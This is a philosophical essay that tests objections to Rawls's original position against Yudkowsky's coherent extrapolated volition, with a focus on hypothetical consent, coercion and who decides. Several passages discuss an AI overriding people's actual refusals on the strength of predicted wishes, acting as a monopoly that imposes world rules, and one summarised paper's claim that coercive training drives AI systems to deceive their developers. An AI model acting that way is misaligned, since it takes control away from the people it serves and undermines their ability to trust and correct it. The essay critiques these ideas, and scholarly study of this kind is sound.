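# Where the analogy between Rawls's original position and extrapolated volition breaks down

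## The two devices and how an objection can pass from one to the other

The original position is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls used to work out which principles a just society would follow. He imagined people choosing those principles without knowing who in the society they would be. In 2004, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and then act on the wishes they would then have in common.

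Rawls and Yudkowsky both take their answer from hypothetical choosers in conditions that no one has ever been in. Philosophers have criticized the original position for more than fifty years, so there are many existing objections to test against coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Some of them may apply. Others attack a part of Rawls's construction that Yudkowsky's lacks, and an objection could also do more damage to CEV than it ever did to the original position. Telling these cases apart requires looking closely at the details.

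### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) made the social contract of Locke, Rousseau and Kant more abstract. The people in his contract agree once on principles of justice, rather than founding a particular state or setting up a form of government. They then follow those principles in choosing a constitution and, after that, a legislature to make laws.

The principles regulate what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, the way its major institutions, taken as one system, assign fundamental rights and duties and divide the gains from cooperation. His examples include legal protection for freedom of thought, competitive markets, private property in the means of production and the monogamous family. He starts there because everyone is born into some position within these institutions, and that position strongly affects how their life goes. Religion is not part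 of the basic structure, however much it matters to believers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, this is because a society can do without religion, but no society lasts long without some rules of property or some form of the family.

Rawls calls the imagined choosers "the parties". They are rational in the economist's narrow sense that they choose effective means to their ends. They feel no envy, so none of them would accept a loss merely to see the others lose too. They also take no interest in one another's interests, so they make no concessions out of kindness to each other. This does not make them selfish, since a party may have a faith to advance or a family to protect.

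The veil of ignorance hides nearly all particular facts from the parties. They do not know their class or social position, their intelligence or strength, their religion or other aims in life, or even whether they dislike risk. They also do not know how rich or advanced their society is, or which generation they belong to. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, while a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. Without this knowledge, neither can tailor the principles to his own advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Locke's social contract to show what can happen without the veil. Locke's parties know who they are, so women and propertyless men could rationally give up their equal political rights to get the other benefits of living under a government, leaving a state run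 by propertied men.

The parties keep all general knowledge. They understand economics, psychology and how political life works, and they know that their society faces the ordinary conditions, such as moderate scarcity, that make rules of justice necessary.

Other philosophers have wanted the chooser to know more. John Harsanyi, an economist who used a similar device to defend a form of utilitarianism, imagined a chooser who knows everyone's desires and circumstances and is ignorant only of which person he is. Philosophers call that a "thin" veil and Rawls's a "thick" one. Rawls excluded existing desires from the reasoning because people form their desires under existing institutions. In a segregated society many of those desires will be racist, so giving all desires equal weight is a poor way to judge whether segregation is just.

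Behind the thick veil, the parties do not know what they want, so they seem to have no basis for choosing. Rawls addresses this with primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life. The main ones are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, and income and wealth, and he later adds self-respect. Each party assumes that more of these is better than less. Once the veil is lifted, some people may find that they do not want so much money, perhaps for religious reasons, but nobody will force them to take it.

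The parties compare a list of established theories of justice, including several kinds of utilitarianism, and they must assume that everyone in the society will know which principles they picked. Rawls argues that they would pick two principles. The first requires equality in basic rights and duties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if these bring compensating benefits to everyone, and in particular to the least advantaged. The first has priority, so no one may trade away a basic liberty for economic gain. Under the second, a gap in prospects between a person born into the entrepreneurial class and one born among unskilled labourers is just only if narrowing it would leave the labourers even worse off, for instance because the better prospects of entrepreneurs encourage innovation from which labourers eventually gain. (Rawls does not claim that economies work this way,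 only that someone defending the gap has to argue something of the kind.) A utilitarian could accept permanent losses for some people if the gains to others were large enough. Rawls thinks that no party would agree to that, since any of them might be the one who loses.

The original position is hypothetical, and Rawls anticipates the question of why anyone should care what people would agree to in it. He answers that its description combines only conditions that "we do in fact accept", or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to accept, such as that people should not tailor principles to their own case. He adds that anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing within its restrictions. He also checks the principles chosen there against moral judgments that people hold with great confidence, such as that religious intolerance is unjust. If a principle conflicts with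 such a judgment, either the judgment or the description of the original position has to change. Rawls revises one or the other until the principles and judgments fit, and he calls the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, addressed a different problem. He asked what goal programmers should give an AI if they knew how to make it keep that goal while it rewrote itself into something far more intelligent than any human. He rejected proposals to write down a short list of moral principles, mostly because their proponents made no provision for the list being wrong. He wanted to refer the question back to humanity, but what people ask for can differ from what they want.

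Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's terminology, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B but gives Fred box A because he asked for it has not helped him.

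Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what this Fred would want a safe AI's code to look like. By the time Fred could answer, he would have had years of education and rejected many of the beliefs he grew up with, and his present self might not recognize him. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

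Two more measures, spread and muddle, accompany it. Spread is unpredictability. If the best prediction anyone can make is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, his volition about the banana is spread out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he did not. Yudkowsky described all three measures as makeshift and expected to replace them.

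He defined CEV in one long sentence, "in poetic terms", and then explained its clauses. The example of Fred and the diamond illustrates the first, "knew more". "Thought faster" covers thinking better as well as more quickly. A person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

"Were more the people we wished we were" goes well beyond correcting factual mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. Fred now intends to kill a man called Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. Yudkowsky supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind and see that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and an extrapolated Fred with less hatred in him is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's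 volition, and rates this as a medium-distance extrapolation. Extrapolating Fred's volition here requires choosing between his hatred and his belief about hatred, and Yudkowsky chooses the one that Fred himself would endorse.

The last clause describing the chooser is "had grown up farther together". People change in each other's company, so the AI should model how they would develop together, rather than how each would develop alone.

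The rest of the sentence concerns what to do with the results. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. It should act where people's wishes reinforce one another, weighing the strength and clarity of those wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one in 60%. It should count only those desires that a person would want counted. The procedure must be able to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

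This final provision is why Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic. A "dynamic", in his usage, is a procedure for extrapolating volitions, and the initial one is the version that programmers write. It only has to be good enough to find out what procedure people would prefer to it. The successor might be a constitution, a legislature or something that extrapolates nothing. If spread and muddle are too great for any answer, the AI must not guess and should instead call a programmer or shut itself down.

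Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this while writing. He had wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If our distant extrapolated selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one alive today could follow, that would be a fair reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. Two days later he worried that rules of this kind could make the first version too hard to replace, so he moved them to a list of features that a later system might adopt. Critics of CEV's rules of agreement are therefore objecting to something Yudkowsky himself held only tentatively.

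Yudkowsky imagined that an AI would find out what people would want by modeling each person's mind in as much detail as the question needs. The AI would estimate what would happen if that mind gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or matured for another fifty years. He wanted to turn the question of what people would want into a factual one, with an answer that an intelligent machine could approximate.

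Yudkowsky no longer offers CEV as a goal for the first powerful AI. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a restatement last edited in August 2023, he reserves it for developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal. He suggests that it might suit a project's second AI, and that the first should carry out limited tasks. In the restatement, the imagined people know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments as fast as it can, and understand and control themselves better. The short list of changes no longer includes growing up together. In June 2022 he had written more bluntly, in a piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the values in question were too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. These doubts are about whether anyone could build CEV. He still describes it as the ideal target for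 those who could hit it, and the objections to Rawls bear on it as an ideal.

### When an objection transfers

In both devices, a hypothetical person chooses under better conditions than real people do, and the choice is supposed to guide what happens in the real world. But Rawls improves the chooser by taking knowledge away, while Yudkowsky does so by adding it. Behind the veil, Fred would not know that he likes diamonds, whereas his extrapolated self would know both that he likes them and which box to open.

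Yudkowsky's essay contains something like a veil, though it lies outside the extrapolation. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the whole world. Yudkowsky replies that he will delete people's own names from any advice they give him about what an AI should do, and see what general policy is left. This is very close to Rawls's ban on tailoring principles to one's own case, though Yudkowsky does not mention Rawls. But he uses the deletion to defend CEV against rival goals, and the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates keep their names. An Alignment Forum article on extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means lists the theory's closest academic relatives. They include reflective equilibrium and theories that define the good by what an ideal adviser would recommend, but not the original position.

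An objection to the original position applies to CEV only if CEV shares the particular feature that the objection attacks. A general resemblance between the two devices is not enough. Even when they share that feature, Rawls's reply to the objection may depend on something else that CEV lacks. If it does, the objection is stronger against CEV than it was against Rawls; if the reply works equally well for both, the objection is about as strong against each.

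In the early 1980s, Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel objected that nobody can choose rationally without knowing their own basic aims and commitments. The objection applies to Rawls's thick veil, which hides those aims, and Rawls uses primary goods to answer it. It doesn't apply to CEV, which has no such veil. Extrapolation begins from a model of Fred's actual mind, including his aims, so it doesn't need primary goods to stand in for them. One could still reasonably worry that a long-distance Fred would have aims the present Fred cannot understand, but that worry is about changed aims rather than hidden ones and needs its own argument.

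Ronald Dworkin's objection that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anybody works differently. Neither device involves an actual agreement, since Fred has not agreed to his extrapolated wishes any more than citizens have agreed to Rawls's principles. Rawls can reply that readers accept the conditions of the original position and can work through the argument themselves, but Yudkowsky cannot say the same for CEV. Showing Fred the diamond in the box example would be simple enough. On the large questions, though, Yudkowsky guessed that a CEV would hurt people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies, so they would get the result without the argument. He also denied that a CEV has any moral authority, which may be the start of a defence, though a different one from Rawls's.

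## From 1973: whether a hypothetical agreement can justify anything

### The poker hand and the painting

Rawls's two principles are cautious, and many of his early critics argued that only cautious people would choose them. In his 1973 essay *The Original Position*, Dworkin set that dispute aside. He supposed that the parties would choose exactly what Rawls said they would, and asked why their choice should matter to actual people, none of whom are in the original position.

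Dworkin calls a hypothetical contract "no contract at all". If someone signs an actual contract that is a bad deal because he miscalculated, the fact that he signed is still a strong reason to hold him to it. Nobody signed Rawls's contract, so it gives no such reason.

He illustrates this with a game of poker. In the middle of a hand, two players find that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. The first player could say that the other would certainly have accepted this rule if someone had raised it before the game. That is probably true, but Dworkin thinks it adds nothing to the real argument, which is that throwing the hand in is fair and sensible. If the winning player can meet that argument, he has nothing left to answer.

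Sometimes the hypothetical agreement doesn't even point to a good argument. Suppose the second player was so keen to play that he would have given in to any rule the first insisted on. He can admit that he would have agreed and still deny that the rule binds him, since nobody asked him and he never did agree.

In the next case, a man does not know on Monday what his painting is worth, and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed to that price on Monday. Dworkin thinks an argument from the original position makes the same mistake, because it holds people who know who they are to a choice they would have made in ignorance.

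A defender of Rawls could drop the appeal to agreement and argue that the two principles are in everyone's interest. Dworkin replies that this phrase has two senses. Betting on the horse with the best odds is in my antecedent interest, given what I know before the race, while betting on the horse that wins is in my actual interest. The two principles cannot be in everyone's actual interest, because some people will discover, once the veil lifts, that they would have done better under another rule, such as one that maximizes average utility. The principles might be in everyone's antecedent interest, but antecedent interest changes with knowledge. Before a race, it might have been in a man's interest to sell his ticket on a longshot for twice what he paid, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take it from him at that price when the longshot is about to win.

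The defender can also reply that the veil hides only what people ought to ignore anyway. Dworkin answers that Rawls could have achieved this by letting the parties know all about themselves and banning obviously unfair principles, such as special advantages for named individuals. The veil goes further, because it changes what it is rational for the parties to want. People who knew they were talented might well prefer a riskier principle than Rawls's. If that principle is obviously unfair, we can reject it without the original position. If it isn't, a choice made in ignorance does not show what is in the interest of talented people who know their talents.

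Dworkin does allow that hypothetical consent sometimes counts. His example is a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would accept a blood transfusion, this helps justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor for it. The man's will already inclined towards the transfusion when the doctor acted and in those circumstances, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

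Rawls answers that the original position rests on conditions people already accept. This answer gives up the claim that Dworkin attacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agreement imposes no new obligations. If I accept the conditions, I am committed to the principles that follow from them, whether or not I consent to those principles or like them when I see them.

Dworkin quotes the passage in which Rawls gives this answer, and concludes that the original position is a halfway point in a deeper theory, whose assumptions he then tries to find. He also says he finds the original position a persuasive way to think about justice. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, points out that Dworkin's own later theory of equality uses a hypothetical insurance scheme to decide how to compensate people for disability, ill health or a lack of marketable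 skills. Dworkin's objection was to treating hypothetical agreement as if it were binding in the way actual agreement is.

### Fred hears the argument and refuses

The painting case looks different when the hypothetical chooser knows more than the real one. Suppose that on Monday Fred offers his painting for $100, and an AI knows that it is valuable. A Fred who knew its value would refuse to sell, so the AI should tell him or decline to buy. Extrapolation sides with the Fred of Tuesday, as Dworkin does. It also comes closer to actual interest than to antecedent interest, because it uses the AI's knowledge in place of Fred's. If the AI knows which horse will win, Fred's volition is to bet on that one. (If it doesn't, it is also betting, only at better odds.)

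So the complaint against Rawls that a choice made in ignorance overrules a better informed one does not apply to extrapolated volition. But in the painting case, the owner also refuses to sell. In a reversed case, the owner loves a painting that everyone else finds ugly, but after fifty years of studying art he would agree with them and gladly sell it for $100. A court still shouldn't make him sell it today. The hypothetical owner is now the better informed of the two, but the forced sale is unfair because the painting belongs to a man who wants to keep it.

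The poker player who would have given in to pressure is a problem for extrapolation too, since the imagined people grow up together, and people in groups often agree to things because they are tired or want to be liked. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by saying that the procedure may exclude some social influences as not worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Someone still has to distinguish being persuaded from being worn down, and he leaves that to what people would want their extrapolation to count.

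The unconscious patient is a much better model for extrapolation, at least at short distance. Fred wants the diamond now, and would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was in it. His will already inclines towards box B, as the patient's does towards the transfusion. The main difference is that Fred is awake, so a helper could simply tell him. Yudkowsky's list of ways to help Fred includes advising him, opening the boxes for him to see, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and destroying box A. All of these might get him the diamond, but only the first two leave the choice with him.

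Telling him is not always possible. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes someone about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. A bystander knows this but doesn't share a language with the person, and an interpreter would come too late, so the bystander physically holds the person back. The person is conscious and actively refusing, yet the restraint seems permissible because they would change their plans the moment they understood. This is about as far as the comparison with the patient applies. It requires that the person would agree on the basis of aims they already have, and that there is no time to explain.

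At long distance neither condition holds. Present-day Fred finds the extrapolated wish incomprehensible, so his present will does not incline towards it in any ordinary sense, and would do so only after changes that have not happened. Dworkin's remark about the patient's later conversion counts against extrapolation here, because the justification for the transfusion comes from what the man wanted at the time, and his later objection cannot cancel it. If an AI working at long distance predicted the conversion, and thought that greater knowledge would lead to it, it would have a reason to withhold the blood from a man who wanted it.

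Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, if Fred hears the argument and still says no, "that settles it". He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thinks a helpful friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's volitions and have evolved a strong tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He recognizes some dangerous exceptions, such as parents and children.

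He then gives Fred a genie. When it tries to explain why one of Fred's wishes is dangerous, Fred indignantly tells it to stop talking back and follow orders, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky does not think giving Fred such a genie would be helping him. He sees little moral difference between murdering someone with a genie and murdering them with a bullet, and concludes that genies and humans need different precautions.

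Both of his reasons for respecting a friend's refusal concern the faults of the person who wants to help. An AI that predicted Fred accurately and had no urge to meddle would have neither fault, so Fred's "no" would count for much less. That seems wrong in the case of the ugly painting, where the owner's refusal counts however well the buyer can predict him.

The story of the genie also does not justify doing something to Fred that he has considered and rejected. Refusing to carry out a wish that would kill him is different, because it is like refusing to sell him poison, and a shopkeeper does not need Fred's hypothetical consent for that. Yudkowsky's early rule that the AI should find it easier to prevent things than to cause them would have reflected some of this difference, but he moved that rule out of the first version.

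CEV retains a weaker protection. Yudkowsky writes that Fred's immediate decision counts for something in his volition, but the prediction that a future Fred would shriek in horror may outweigh it. If Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond could be in box B, and would still be indignant at finding box A empty, Yudkowsky classes his volition as muddled. Fred's refusal is therefore evidence about what he wants, and the AI may find stronger evidence to the contrary.

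Yudkowsky is uneasy about the longest-distance extrapolations. He can imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason. He suggests letting people's medium-distance volitions decide whether to trust their long-distance ones. This makes trusting the long-distance volitions less arbitrary, but medium-distance Fred has had an education that the real Fred lacks, so his permission is hypothetical too.

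### Two defences of hypothetical consent

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls Dworkin's objection "the standard indictment" because so many philosophers accept it. She agrees that hypothetical consent cannot license force. If I hire someone to weed my garden for $25 and then don't pay, he has a right to the money. If he weeds it without asking, he has no right to the money, even if he is correct that I would have agreed to pay $25.

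Stark defends hypothetical consent by giving it another use. Most moral duties never depended on consent, since nobody thinks the duty not to harm people applies only to those who agreed to it. A theorist can therefore use hypothetical agreement to work out what morality requires without claiming that anyone actually agreed. In politics, Stark separates whether a principle is justified from whether anyone must obey it. For example, Canada's government may be legitimate, but a United States citizen living at home has no obligation to obey its laws. Hypothetical consent can show that a principle is justified, but a state needs a further argument to enforce it.

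She also has an answer to the poker case, where the agreement seemed to add nothing to the fairness of the rule. On her reading, Rawls says that his principles are just because people reasoning under fair conditions would choose them, not that the parties choose them because they are just. Removing the hypothetical choice would therefore remove the justification.

This defence suits an extrapolation that produces advice. If better informed people would choose some rule, and they are similar enough to real people, then real people have a reason to adopt it and can do so voluntarily. How similar they must be is a serious question for CEV. Stark warns that a theory must not idealize its choosers so far that their rules no longer apply to actual people. Fred with a map of the boxes is clearly similar enough, but a Fred who has matured for centuries and become incomprehensible probably is not.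 None of these reasons would permit an AI to act on the answer over anyone's objection. Unless Fred liked the weeds, an AI that weeds his garden for free is easier to justify than the man who wanted $25.

Enoch goes further than Stark, and argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes do the work of the real thing. He first sets out the poker objection as an argument about the unconscious patient:

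1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the fact that she would have consented.
2. She would have consented in virtue of certain reasons, for instance that she wants to go on living.
3. If A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of her reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 and rejects the move to step 5. He draws an analogy with chemistry. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but if several structures would have had the same effect on an organism, the best explanation of that effect is that the substance is soluble. Similarly, the patient might have consented because she feared death, obeyed doctors blindly or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, since the patient would have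 said yes in each case.

Conditions such as "if she were conscious" or "if he knew about the bridge" pass this test. Enoch is more doubtful about "if he were rational", because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking what there is good reason to accept, in which case those reasons provide the justification. This is less of a problem for CEV, because Yudkowsky describes better thinking as giving a person's existing ways of thinking more computing power, so Fred need not respond to the correct moral reasons.

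To find out which hypothetical wishes matter, Enoch compares unconscious patients who would have refused a transfusion had they been awake, including a Christian Scientist and a man terrified of needles. He judges that the doctor may treat the man, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, because her refusal goes deeper. She identifies with her faith and wants it to guide what she does, whereas he may regard his fear as a nuisance and wish to be rid of it. Giving blood to her, but not to him, is therefore a kind of assault on who the patient is.

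This is close to what Yudkowsky says about Fred and Steve. Fred's hatred of Steve is like the terror of needles: he has it but does not endorse it. Fred hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. An AI that leaves the murder out of Fred's volition is following a commitment that Fred already has. Enoch's argument supports the clause "were more the people we wished we were" more than any other clause in the definition of CEV.

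Enoch's argument gives less support to "knew more" than one would expect. He stipulates that the Christian Scientist would give up her faith if she were rational, yet still finds it worse to transfuse her than to transfuse the man who fears needles. If more knowledge would also make her give up her faith, an extrapolation that added it would produce a woman who wants the blood, and an AI that follows her volition would give it. In Enoch's terms, the extrapolation would first have removed the part of her that made the transfusion an assault. He supports extrapolating from a person's present deep commitments, with the shallow obstacles cleared away, so his argument gives less support to an extrapolation that removes more of those commitments.

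Even within these limits, the verdicts are not always clear. Enoch considers an unconscious Christian Scientist who is as devout as the first, but who would have weakened and asked for the blood when faced with death. He is unsure whether the doctor should follow her faith or the request she would have made. An AI extrapolating the volition of billions of people would constantly meet such cases.

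Enoch calls the concern about assaulting someone's self "nonalienation" and distinguishes it from sovereignty, which is about who gets to decide. His example of sovereignty is a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments depends on salt. But it is his dinner and his body, and if he insists, she should respect his actual decision, even if he would have decided differently under better conditions. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can satisfy a concern for nonalienation but never a concern for sovereignty.

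He thinks that sovereignty matters enormously in politics. A dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, because the people it governed would have no say. He concludes that attempts to base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless". (He also doubts that Dworkin's criticism was fair to Rawls, though he doesn't pursue the point.)

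Enoch's general rule is that idealized responses may replace actual ones only if they still serve the purpose for which the actual ones mattered. A thirsty person wants water to quench their thirst, and water that would have been there under other conditions does not quench it. The rule gives a mixed result for CEV. One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to help people, and an accurate model of what they would want can serve that aim. Another is to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, and he counts it as an advantage that humanity never hands its destiny to an external god. This second aim concerns who decides, and even an accurate prediction of people's decisions does not let them make those decisions themselves.

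### Acting without authority

Rawls offers a justification for his two principles but has no means of enforcing them, so a reader who rejects them can ignore them. Yudkowsky's CEV would be the most powerful thing on Earth and would use that power, but he writes that it has "no moral authority" and that he would not be under the slightest obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He describes it as simply something that humans built and that reflects humanity "in an odd but useful way".

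The disclaimer answers part of Dworkin's objection. Yudkowsky says that an agreement Fred never made can't oblige him to obey or believe anything, so nobody has to explain how it could. This modest position is preferable to one in which people must treat a computer's output as the moral truth. But Dworkin framed his objection around enforcement. He asked whether it would be fair to make the poker player throw in his hand or the owner sell his painting, and telling either man that he was free to disagree would do little to answer his complaint.

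Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish authority from coercion. Someone with authority can issue commands that give other people real reasons to act. Someone with coercive power can restrict what other people are free to do without issuing a command. Their example is a self-driving car whose built-in norms stop it from exceeding a certain speed, without any instruction to its owner to drive slower. They are writing about ordinary AI products, and they hold that the coercer is whoever chose the norms, with the AI only as the means.

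The point about the car applies with more force to CEV. Yudkowsky hoped that a CEV would settle on a small set of "background rules" for the world and leave the details of individual lives alone. He means rules in the sense of how nature behaves, and his example of a current one is that people age, weaken and die. Such a rule involves no command or claim of authority, but it can restrict people more completely than any law because nobody can break it.

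Whether an AI coerces people depends on what alternatives they have. Steingrüber and Baum point out that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce its user if another assistant will buy it, or if the user can walk to a shop. It may coerce the user if it has become the only practical way to shop. They therefore recommend safeguards against monopoly, so that people can always turn to an AI with different norms. CEV, as described in 2004, is a monopoly by design. If it ended ageing but let anyone who wished grow old, it would take little from those people. But someone who objected to living in a world without natural death could not live anywhere else.

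Coercion needs a justification, and the best one would be proof that the imposed values are correct. Steingrüber and Baum think nobody can offer such proof while reasonable people disagree so deeply about morality, which leaves a "justificatory gap". Supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill it by giving everyone affected a say in an AI's norms. CEV similarly consults everyone and favours no particular doctrine, but it does so through models of people, so nobody actually has a say and Dworkin's objection applies again.

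Letting people vote would not remove every difficulty. Steingrüber and Baum note that any democratic procedure needs rules, that these rules rest on moral assumptions such as equality between voters, and that some of the people affected may reasonably reject those assumptions. Yudkowsky's provision for the procedure to replace itself does not avoid this problem, because the approval for the replacement would also come from extrapolated people. Steingrüber and Baum also mention a justification that needs no consent, a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", under which a decision-maker weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be correct and picks the option with the highest total. A defender of CEV could similarly argue that extrapolation is the best available guess about what is right, but the case for coercion would then be only as strong as the case for that guess.

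As Stark reads him, Rawls bases citizens' duty to comply with just institutions on a natural duty of justice, not on their hypothetical agreement to those institutions. The natural duty requires people to support just institutions that exist and apply to them. Rawls argues for it from the original position too, but because it is a moral duty, it does not need actual consent. CEV has no similar basis if people owe it no deference, as Yudkowsky accepts. His disclaimer therefore makes CEV's use of power harder to justify, because an authority that people had a duty to respect would at least have a claim to enforce its rules.

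Yudkowsky does offer other grounds. He describes the work of a CEV as "emergency first aid", and in 2004 he believed that without a successful project of this kind, someone's badly designed AI would probably kill everyone. This returns to the example of the doctor and the bleeding man, and in a real emergency of that sort it is a strong argument. It justifies stopping the catastrophe, and perhaps some further measures that almost everyone would welcome at short distance, but not much more. A doctor who has stopped the bleeding should wait for the patient to wake up before making larger changes to his life. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want a CEV to stop at first aid and not decide their futures for them, but he left it to the extrapolation to confirm this.

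In an exchange included in the essay, Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that it didn't sound right for a CEV to be able to coerce individuals. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a first version that allows coercion. He defended the design by arguing that a collective procedure can later turn itself into one that gives each person their own way, while the reverse change is impossible. This is the kind of independent argument Dworkin asked for, since it doesn't depend on what anyone would have agreed to. It is a good reason to keep the choice between the two systems open, but it gives little justification for coercing anyone in the meantime.

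He also suggested a safeguard called the Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and approve or reject it. This would be actual consent, but from one person on behalf of several billion. In Enoch's example, it would be like a thoughtful neighbour approving the decision about the salt.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that developers now force AI systems to comply with human values by threatening to modify or destroy them, and that this will drive capable systems to deceive developers. She proposes a social contract on terms that the AI would have rational reasons to accept. She does not address the consent of the people the AI acts on. Her proposal is still an awkward comparison for CEV, because CEV has no step at which those people accept or refuse anything.

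Yudkowsky expected people's actual decisions to eventually replace extrapolated ones. As people became wiser and better informed, their choices would come to match what they would have wanted on reflection, and their direct votes could then determine their volition. He thought this would follow naturally from the design, without a special rule. Until then, the AI would act on its own estimate of whether people were ready to decide for themselves.

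## From 1973: whether the result is built into the starting conditions

### Goods that suit some lives better than others

Thomas Nagel reviewed Rawls's book in the same year as Dworkin, in "Rawls on Justice". Dworkin had asked why the parties' choice should matter to anyone, while Nagel objected that Rawls had already biased that choice when he decided what the parties should want.

Behind the veil the parties want primary goods, which Nagel thought were far more useful for some plans of life than for others. Money, liberties and opportunities are ideal for a woman who wants to go her own way, but do much less for one who thinks a good life is possible only in a village where everyone keeps the same faith and nobody grows rich. That life depends on how her neighbours live, which income can't secure. According to Adrian Piper's summary of the charge in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, primary goods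 bias the choice towards individualism, so the parties may commit themselves to arrangements that go against their deepest convictions. Piper mentions a similar objection by Adina Schwartz, in which a party turns out to be a socialist and cannot accept a society based on wanting more wealth.

Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, concludes that the veil works only if primary goods are neutral, and that Rawls cannot make them neutral. The veil removes every aim on which people differ, so all the parties reason alike and any one of them can decide for everybody. Their only remaining motive is the wish for more primary goods. If that wish favours some plans of life, the agreement is unanimous only because the people who would have objected don't yet know who they are.

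Rawls's partial answer is that the original position is fair between persons, which is different from being fair between plans of life. The religious villager keeps her freedom of worship and may found her village with anyone who wants to join. She cannot have a whole society that lives by her faith, and it isn't obvious that she has a right to one. This seems reasonable, but it defends the tilt on moral grounds rather than showing that there is none.

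Piper notices that these critics treat the parties as people with continuing lives, who will remember the choice and may regret it. Real socialists can make the same complaint, because they would have to live under the principles even if the parties are only a device for arranging reasons and so never discover that they are socialists.

CEV has no primary goods and starts from the villager's actual faith, so Nagel's charge does not apply to it in its original form, but a similar charge does. "Knew more" and "thought faster" suit people whose aims survive much information and argument, such as a scientist, better than a man who values obedience to his elders above thinking for himself. Yudkowsky's definition gives this man some protection, since it counts only the desires he would want counted, and he might not want the results of the extra thinking to count. But the AI finds out what he would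 want counted by extrapolating him, so the extra thinking may already have influenced the answer.

### How Rawls revises the original position

Rawls is open about having designed the original position, and in a passage that Dworkin quotes, he says that each aspect of it "can be given supporting grounds". Kis sets out the grounds for the veil of ignorance. People are responsible for their choices, but not for their natural talents or the family they are born into, so it is arbitrary if some people get more because of their talents or family. Parties who knew these facts about themselves could bargain for such advantages, so they must not know them. Rawls's two principles do not appear in any of these steps, and someone who rejected the principles could still accept the steps.

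Rawls could not have let the parties choose the starting conditions themselves. As Kis explains, that would take a second contract to set the terms of the first, a third to set the terms of the second, and so on forever. Rawls stops this regress with reflective equilibrium.

Suppose the contract has no veil. A landowner with a year's grain in his barn bargains with labourers who will soon be hungry, and they all agree that he should keep nine tenths of the harvest. Everyone gains from the agreement, but it conflicts with most people's firm judgment that being hungry doesn't make a tenth of the harvest a just share. Rawls puts it more generally: "To each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice." Either the judgment or the contract must be revised, and there is an independent reason to revise the contract, since nobody deserves the property he is born with. So Rawls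 hides from each party whether he is a landowner or a labourer. A man who may turn out to be a labourer won't accept a tenth, and the new agreement is then tested against other firm judgments.

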